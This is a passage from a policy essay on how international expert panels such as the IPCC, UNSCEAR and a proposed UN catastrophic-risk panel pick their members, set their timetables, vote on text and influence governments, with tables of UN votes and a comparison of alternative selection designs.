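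Some observers suspect other motives. Lindsey Fielder-Cook of the Quaker UN Office, who watched the Lima talks, told Carbon Brief (*Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history*, 2025) that the blocking countries had "serious and genuine concerns" about fairness. But she noticed that small island states and many of the least developed countries, which have even fewer staff, did not complain about review times. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, also sees both obstruction and legitimate complaints. Both are probably right, since a government that sells oil can be short of reviewers and also welcome a delay.

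The disagreement is over less than a year. When governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they narrowed seven timetables to four (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). All four scheduled the first volume, on the physical science, for April or May 2028. Two scheduled the others for completion by September or October of that year. The slowest, which Russia called "the ideal one", scheduled the volume on impacts for April 2029 and the one on cutting emissions for July. Under the fourth, the impacts volume would have come out before the stocktake ended, but the emissions volume would not.

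Varadhan (2026) reported in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that the talks ran past their scheduled end on the last day, many delegates from small island states and the least developed countries had to leave, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session.

The dispute had also spread to the budget. The timetables start to differ in 2027, when the IPCC has to pay for particular author meetings and reviews, so some governments opposed budgets that seemed to favour a timetable they did not want. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat could not spend even the money it had. At an online session in early December, governments agreed to a partial budget for 2027 and postponed the decision on dates until they meet in Singapore in March.

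The IPCC's press release welcomed the "constructive tone" of the talks. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the first Working Group, called the release "misleading" because work could continue only "under very difficult conditions". Skea called the budget a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor internet connections and power cuts would make it hard to take part. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to.

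Skea had said that the volumes could all come out in 2028 only if governments chose a timetable by the end of 2026. If he was right, the deferral has given the countries that wanted later dates most of what they wanted without their having to persuade anyone. The IPCC decides by consensus, so a minority that prefers no decision can keep withholding its agreement.

None of this delay comes from how the IPCC recruits scientists. The authors were in place by August 2025, met that December and had drafts out for review a year later. In spring 2026 Skea said that the science "has not been held up". The same governments would still be arguing over the dates if academies or a Secretary-General had chosen all 664 authors. But the uncertainty has been hard on the authors, who are volunteers and don't know when their work will end.

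### Influence or coincidence?

Much of the evidence that governments act on a panel's findings comes from people who work for the panel. Crick, for example, states in a slide presentation that UNSCEAR provided the technical basis for the 1963 test-ban treaty and for cuts in radiation limits in 1996. One can check such a claim by asking what governments were already planning and whether they could have learned the same thing elsewhere.

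The claim about radiation limits holds up fairly well. In 1988 UNSCEAR raised its estimates of cancer risk, largely because of new research on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Two years later the ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20, and the IAEA's safety standards followed in 1996. The lower limit can be clearly traced to UNSCEAR's work, but the ICRP would probably have cut it anyway, because a US academy committee had examined much the same data and also raised its estimates.

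The test ban is a harder case. UNSCEAR's reports probably made atmospheric tests more difficult to defend, but it is impossible to say how much sooner the ban came because of them. The treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground. Worry about fallout could explain those terms, but so could governments' failure for years to agree on inspections, since underground tests were the hardest to detect from abroad. The Cuban missile crisis, less than a year earlier, had also given both superpowers a reason to reach an agreement.

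The same problem affects the SCOPE study of nuclear war. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986, the year the study's second volume came out, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to act. But he meant research older than the SCOPE volumes, and the Soviet Union also badly needed to spend less on weapons.

Judging by the order of events, the IPCC deserves only part of the credit it often gets for the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2 degrees and trying for 1.5. Small island states were demanding a 1.5-degree limit by 2009, and the IPCC's Fifth Assessment contained little about how to achieve it. Governments wrote the figure into the agreement in 2015 and then asked the IPCC to study it.

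The IPCC report that governments had asked for came out in October 2018, and its influence is easier to trace. A week later the British government asked its official climate advisers whether the country needed a tougher target. Relying heavily on the IPCC's findings, they recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and the target became law in June 2019. Large protests that spring added to the pressure for a tougher target, but the government had asked for advice before them.

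Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics says IPCC authors attended the workshops of the first global stocktake, which ended in 2023, and pushed back when countries made weak arguments. He thinks this established that national pledges fell far short of the goal. De Pryck points out that governments also submitted work by the UN Environment Programme, the International Energy Agency and Oxfam. Matti Goldberg, formerly of the UN climate secretariat, thinks new IPCC volumes would put more pressure on countries in 2028 but wouldn't change their "fundamental calculations of interest".

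These are informed opinions rather than measurements. If the second stocktake goes ahead without the IPCC's volumes on impacts and emissions, researchers can compare it with the first. A much weaker outcome would suggest that the IPCC had mattered, although the withdrawal of the United States could also explain it.

### What became of the pandemic panel's advice

The pandemic panel's report of May 2021 made specific proposals, often with deadlines, so it is easier to check what governments did with them.

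| Proposal | What governments did |
|---|---|
| Adopt a pandemic treaty within six months | Adopted one in May 2025, leaving the rules on sharing samples of viruses for later |
| Raise $5–10 billion a year for preparedness | Set up a fund at the World Bank in 2022, with pledges of well under $5 billion in total over its first years |
| Raise member states' dues to two-thirds of WHO's core budget | Agreed in 2022 to aim for half by about 2030 |
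| Let WHO send investigators to an outbreak without waiting for permission | Left this out when they revised the health regulations in 2024 |
| Create a council of world leaders on health threats | Did not create it |
| Limit WHO's Director-General to a single seven-year term | Re-elected Tedros for a second five-year term in 2022 |

Governments adopted one of these six proposals, three and a half years late, partly followed two, and did not adopt the other three. They were more willing to set up funds and negotiate texts than to give WHO power over themselves.

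The panel may have had little influence even on the treaty. More than 20 national leaders had called for one in March 2021, six weeks before the report. The panel endorsed an idea that was already popular, and its co-chairs then spent years publicly reminding governments of the report's other recommendations.

The academies' 2010 review of the IPCC had more effect. By May 2011 governments had created an executive committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, as the review had recommended. The review clearly influenced the policy, which drew on the American rules that the reviewers had suggested. But these were easy reforms to one organisation, and governments still declined to appoint an executive director, which the reviewers had also wanted.

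### Do governments heed only the panels they helped to staff?

Defenders of government nomination often argue that governments ignore reports by people they had no part in choosing. If true, this would be a strong reason to accept some loss of independence. Some cases support the claim and others contradict it.

| | Governments acted | Governments ignored or resisted the findings |
|---|---|---|
| They helped to choose the experts | Ended production of halons on the ozone panel's advice; Britain's 2050 target | France's atmospheric nuclear tests; Saudi Arabia's response to the 2018 climate report |
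| They had little or no say | The 2010 review of the IPCC; radiation limits in countries with no seat on UNSCEAR | The Global Biodiversity Assessment; most of the pandemic panel's proposals |

The standard example for the argument is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which scientists wrote independently of governments. The ozone panel also supports it, since governments nominated many of its experts and accepted its advice that existing halon stocks would be enough.

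Several cases weaken the argument that taking part in a panel leads governments to act on its findings. France had a seat on UNSCEAR from the start and sent its own scientists, but it stayed out of the test-ban treaty and kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974. In October 2018, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States, as members of the IPCC, accepted the summary of its report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, they joined Kuwait in refusing to let the meeting "welcome" the report. Several of the countries now holding up the timetable for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment also nominated scientists to write the assessment.

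Governments also follow experts they had no part in choosing. Only eight of the European Union's 27 members have seats on UNSCEAR. The other 19 apply the same EU radiation limits, which are based on ICRP recommendations that draw on UNSCEAR's work. Their regulators seem content to trust a body with a long record.

These cases are not a proper test of whether nominating experts makes governments more likely to act. Governments are more likely to nominate experts to a panel on a subject they already intend to act on, which would make nomination look more effective than it is. Some findings were also much harder to act on than others. Giving up halons was fairly easy once stocks were available, while the 2018 climate report implied that Saudi Arabia should sell much less oil. A country's interests seem to predict its response better than its part in choosing the authors does.

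Who asked for a report may also affect whether governments act on it. The 2010 review and the report on 1.5 degrees both answered requests, whereas the biodiversity scientists chose their own questions. But a request doesn't guarantee that governments will act, as the pandemic panel found.

The political scientist Peter Haas made a subtler case for involving governments in a 1989 study of the Mediterranean cleanup. He found that marine scientists and other experts gained influence inside their own governments and then pushed them towards stricter controls. It helped to have someone at home who understood the science and could argue for it in a ministry. Government nomination can produce such people, but so can the AI safety report's arrangement, in which each country sends an adviser who has no control over the text. If Haas is right, the United States lost more by barring its federal scientists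 from the IPCC than by no longer nominating experts, because a university professor has no colleagues in the departments that write the rules.

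## How could a catastrophic-risk panel combine the models?

The most detailed plan for a cross-hazard panel, by Bressler and Alstott, combines models. Governments would elect the panel's leaders and vote on its text, much as they do in the IPCC, but scientists would recruit the authors directly, without waiting for nominations.

### Elected boards and recruited authors

Under the plan, the UN General Assembly would create the panel by resolution, and each participating country would send one delegate to represent it politically and scientifically. The delegates would elect a four-person executive board and a five-person board for each working group. In the plan's example, one working group covers individual hazards and another covers subjects that bear on all of them, such as forecasting, law and human psychology.

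A report on supervolcanoes would go through five steps.

1. The board of the hazards group proposes the topic. Delegates have a month to vote, and the report goes ahead if 90 per cent of those voting agree.
2. The board picks two team leads. One must be a natural scientist or technical expert and the other a social scientist, and one must come from a developing economy and the other from a developed one. If the board chose Lucía Paredes, the Ecuadorian volcanologist, her partner might be a Japanese economist.
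3. The leads recruit the other authors, with the board's consent. They are all volunteers and have about a year to write a draft.
4. Outside experts review the draft. Delegates comment on the next version and vote on each policy recommendation, and the authors see the tallies.
5. Delegates vote on the final text. They endorse the main findings as a whole, the technical summary section by section and the summary for policymakers line by line. Everything needs 90 per cent.

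Paredes would need the board, rather than her ministry, to notice her. Five people would choose the leads for all the hazards, with no public call to bring them unfamiliar names. The leads would probably then recruit people they already know. The rule about pairs is good, though, because a volcanologist working with an economist is less likely to overlook grain prices.

### What 20 governments could block

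If all 193 UN members sent delegates and voted, the panel could keep a line of text despite 19 refusals, because 174 of 193 is 90.2 per cent. A 20th refusal would reduce support to 89.6 per cent, below the 90 per cent threshold, and the panel would have to remove the line.

A 90 per cent rule is more lenient than the IPCC's consensus rule. Under it, the four governments that refused to "welcome" the 2018 climate report could not have removed a line on their own. In November 2026, opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened a UN agreement on AI weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They would have needed many allies to do this under a 90 per cent rule.

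Still, 20 governments is not many. The nine nuclear-armed states would need only 11 others, and the European Union has 27 members. The number needed also falls with turnout. When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel, 121 states voted or abstained. If that many delegates voted, 13 refusals would be enough. Low turnout is a danger because delegates would often vote remotely and, at least in votes on topics, late votes wouldn't count.

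Recent UN votes give a rough idea of how lines about nuclear weapons or AI might fare. The proposal doesn't specify how to count abstentions, and the choice of method makes a large difference. The table uses the UN General Assembly's record of the vote on the nuclear war panel, three votes from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and a committee vote reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

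| Subject of the vote | Yes–no–abstain | Yes share, ignoring abstentions | Yes share, counting abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the nuclear war panel, 2024 | 136–3–29 | 97.8% | 81.0% |
| Further talks on military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Human control of nuclear command systems, 2025 | 118–9–44 | 92.9% | 69.0% |
| Supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 2025 | 119–45–12 | 72.6% | 67.6% |
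| The UN's role in AI governance, 2026 | 79–57–47 | 58.1% | 43.2% |

(For the last vote, Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions, which would raise the final figure to 44.4 per cent.)

Only the text on military AI reaches 90 per cent whether or not abstentions are counted. The text on nuclear command systems passes narrowly if they aren't, but it would have failed if five of the 44 abstaining states had voted no. In the vote on the nuclear war panel, 20 of the 29 abstaining states were members of NATO. If those 20 opposed a line in a summary, that would be enough to remove it.

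These were political votes, and governments might treat a scientific finding differently. The Arms Control Association reported that France and Britain opposed the nuclear panel partly on the grounds that the effects of nuclear war were already well known, so they would find it awkward to reject a line about smoke and failed harvests. Governments would be much more likely to reject a line advising nuclear states to take their missiles off high alert. The panel's summaries would include such recommendations, which the IPCC avoids, so the 90 per cent rule would probably remove more recommendations than findings.

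On AI, the result could depend on whom a line seemed to favour. Russia drafted the 2026 text on AI governance, and the United States and the European Union objected to it. A finding that a few companies control most of the computing power might divide governments in a similar way, even if every author agreed with it.

The voting rule also fits badly with the panel's purpose. Bressler and Alstott want the panel to report disagreement and uncertainty among experts without necessarily seeking consensus, but the delegates would need something close to consensus on every line. Twenty governments could remove a minority view from the summary because they disliked it, even if it had passed two rounds of expert review. Delegates could also delete a caveat and leave the claim it qualified.

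A co-author of the proposal accepted in an online discussion that the panel's findings might be more conservative than a single country's, but thought they would still be a useful guide to which policies most governments could accept. That is a reasonable argument for voting on recommendations but a poor one for voting on facts. If a factual statement stayed in the report unless two-thirds of delegates voted to remove it, 129 governments would have to object to get it removed, rather than 20.

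### Forty seats for eight hazards

The proposal lists eight hazards: nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, climate change, biodiversity loss, asteroid strikes and other impacts from space, supervolcanoes, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The UN has five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and a Western group that includes Canada and Australia. A panel of 40, the size of the UN's AI panel, could therefore have one expert on each hazard from each region.

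Every region gets eight seats and every hazard gets five, so AI researchers can't crowd out volcanologists. This looks fair, but the seats are hard to fill.

Imagine that 30 people in the world specialise in very large eruptions. Seventeen work in the Western group, eight in Asia-Pacific, four in Latin America, one in Eastern Europe and none in Africa. The East European gets a seat without competition. Sixteen of the 17 Western specialists miss out, perhaps including the second-best in the world. The African seat stays empty unless the panel accepts someone from a neighbouring field, such as an earthquake geologist. If the only East European advises an insurance company, the selectors must choose between a conflict of interest and another empty seat.

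A catastrophic-risk panel would have far more candidates for its AI seats than for its volcano seats. If the 2,600 people who applied for the UN's AI panel competed for five seats, there would be 520 applicants for each. The selectors could insist on high standards for AI but might have to take whoever was available for volcanoes.

On nuclear weapons, the United States, Britain, France and Israel would compete for one Western seat, while Russia would be the only nuclear-armed state competing for the East European one. Five people would also have to cover subjects from fires to farming, for which the UN's nuclear war panel has 21. The panel would have no seats for forecasting, law or the other subjects that affect every hazard. Bressler and Alstott give eight examples of those too, so giving them five seats each would double the panel to 80.

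Looser minimums would work better. A 40-seat panel could guarantee three seats to each hazard and five to each region. The hazard minimums would use 24 seats, leaving 16 for crop scientists, economists, forecasters or extra specialists. Paredes would count towards the minimums for both volcanoes and Latin America, but the panel wouldn't need a volcanologist from every region.

### How other proposals would choose members

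Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2019), in *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, proposed a permanent technical body that would use methods from the insurance industry to advise the UN on catastrophic risks. The body would publish its own reports and could have a subgroup for each risk. They wanted the UN's advisers on these risks to be chosen mainly for their professional credentials. Someone would still have to judge those credentials, and an actuary may not know who is good at AI safety.

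*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a commission on advanced AI have members from many regions in its main decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in its working groups. This division would minimize the harm that diplomatic balancing does to the drafting, but it is harder to achieve on a panel whose 40 members both represent regions and write the report.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a fuller design before the General Assembly chose its own. The Assembly would elect 40 states to a council. The Secretary-General would propose 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry, and the council would approve the list. The experts' draft would be the default text. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would require a two-thirds majority,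 or 27 of the 40.

This rule would protect individual lines of a report better than Bressler and Alstott's would, but it would not make the whole report any safer. The council would also have to approve the final version by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could block it.

Others would not create a panel, at least for now. Benjamin Preston of the research institute RAND argued in *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk*, published in Modern Diplomacy, that the IPCC should define catastrophic climate risk and examine how it could arise. This would need no new selection system, but it would cover only one hazard. The Millennium Project, a futures research network, published an open letter in 2021 asking the UN to study whether an Office on Strategic Threats was feasible.

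### Three possible combinations

A *committee slate* would change the UN AI panel's procedure mainly in who selects the members. Anyone could apply, and governments, academies and scientific unions could nominate candidates. A committee of nine scientists, none of them candidates, would choose the 40 members. The International Science Council and the InterAcademy Partnership would each name three of the nine, and the Secretary-General would name the other three. The committee would consult two outside specialists on each hazard and publish the specialists' names. After 20 days of public comment on the provisional list, the General Assembly would vote on the list as a whole.

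The United States complained that the UN hadn't chosen the AI panel transparently, the Inquirer reported. Publishing the advisers' names and the reasons for each choice would answer much of that complaint, though probably not the American objection to having a panel at all.

An *academy list* would limit whom the appointing official could choose. *Political Problems Facing Governments in Using Scientific Advice* (2008) suggests asking leading research institutions for names and appointing members from their list. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose, and the Senate confirms each of the five members, no more than three of whom can belong to the same party. For a cross-hazard panel, academies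 and unions could propose four people per seat, or 160 in all. The Secretary-General would pick 40 of them, and the Assembly would confirm the selection.

Academies might choose the wrong AI experts even if they looked beyond their own members. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns against treating a general record of machine learning publications as proof that someone can assess catastrophic risks. A researcher who has spent years making image recognition faster may never have thought about how an AI system could escape human control.

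A *state council* would extend Morse and colleagues' design to all the hazards. States would have a real say over the list and the report, through an elected group of 40 rather than the full UN membership. Of the three combinations, this one gives governments the most reason to feel the report is partly theirs.

### Testing the designs

| Design | A major power withdraws | A state objects to one scientist | An urgent question arises |
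|---|---|---|---|
| Bressler and Alstott's panel | Authors can stay, but staff may lose funding | The state has to persuade a board | At least a year and a half |
| Committee slate | Scientists can still apply | The state can comment but has no veto | Weeks, if members have the expertise |
| Academy list | Unions can nominate if the national academy won't | The Secretary-General could quietly pick someone else | Weeks, with unused nominees available to help |
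| State council | The council loses an important member | Fourteen states can reject the list | Weeks or months, without a council vote |

If a major power withdrew, its scientists could keep their places under every design, because no seat belongs to a government. Two Americans are on the UN's AI panel even though their government voted against it. The academy list is a little weaker, since a hostile government could pressure its national academy, so the scientific unions would need the right to nominate the same people. None of the designs could force a government to let its own weapons scientists take part.

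Bressler and Alstott's panel would be safer if it paid its staff from a common fund. Under their plan, each working group would have five to ten staff, paid for by the developed economies with members on its board. If two countries shared the cost and one left, the group could lose half the money for salaries. The IPCC's working group on cutting emissions lost most of its support staff in much the same way in 2025.

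Under the state council, the Assembly could elect another country to the empty seat. But Morse and colleagues think excluding leading AI countries would seriously damage the panel's credibility, and a replacement country with no large AI companies wouldn't repair that damage.

Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee on the AI panel after the Assembly had already voted. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's delegate said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. With a committee slate, Ukraine could have raised the nominee's role at the bank during the comment period, and the selectors could have checked whether the bank had a stake in the panel's findings. If they kept the nominee, Ukraine would have had to persuade a majority to reject all 40 people to remove one.

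Fourteen states on a council could block a whole slate much more easily. The Secretary-General would then be tempted to drop one name to save the rest, which would in practice give an organised minority a veto. The academy list has a less visible weakness, because the Secretary-General would have three unused names for every seat and could replace a controversial scientist with a blander one after a private call from an ambassador. Publishing all 160 names would at least let outsiders ask why a strong candidate was left out. Under Bressler and Alstott's plan, delegates don't vote on authors, so a government would have to win over the working group's board.

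Suppose the ground above a very large magma chamber starts to swell, and governments urgently need to know whether to buy extra grain. Bressler and Alstott's panel would need a month to vote on the topic, about a year to write a draft, several months for expert review and two months for delegates' comments. That comes to about a year and a half before the final vote. Twenty governments could also stop the report at the start by rejecting the topic.

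The state council is faster because its working groups could approve and publish a preliminary version of a special report themselves. Members chosen from a committee slate or an academy list could do the same if their mandate allowed it, as the UN's AI panel did with its brief on loss of control. But three volcano specialists would probably want help, and choosing new members takes months. The panel could keep a roster of people who had already declared their interests and call on them within days. The academy list already provides a roster, since 120 of its 160 nominees would not have seats. A committee could build a similar one from its strongest unsuccessful candidates.

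### Would the panel polarise its subject?

All of these designs would create another international body of experts, which one reader thought was a mistake in the online discussion of Bressler and Alstott's plan. The reader argued that the IPCC grew up when governments were more willing to cooperate, and that it still did not change the course of climate action much. Rivalry between states and hostility to international institutions have since grown, so an IPCC-like panel could make catastrophic risk look like climate change politically and give populists an easy target.

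A co-author of the proposal replied that the IPCC had played little part in polarising climate policy, and that many opponents of climate action take care to agree with its basic findings to avoid seeming unreasonable. Defenders also pointed to IPBES, a newer panel with a similar structure, which nobody had credibly accused of polarising debate about biodiversity. The critic answered that IPBES proved little because hardly anyone in the United States treats biodiversity as a national political issue. The critic's argument was also about what populists could do with a new panel, whatever had caused the division over climate.

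Later events give the critic's argument some support. President Trump's withdrawal order covered both the IPCC and IPBES, so a low profile didn't protect the biodiversity panel. The US delegate appealed to national sovereignty when opposing the UN's AI panel. But these were decisions by one government, and they don't show that a panel makes the public more divided about a risk.

The way a panel chooses its experts can only slightly reduce the danger that politicians will ignore it, because a politician who dislikes the UN may never read the list of members. The proposal called for countries to produce their own assessments as well, as the United States has done on climate. An American senator who would ignore a UN panel's warning about engineered viruses might listen to the same warning from American scientists.
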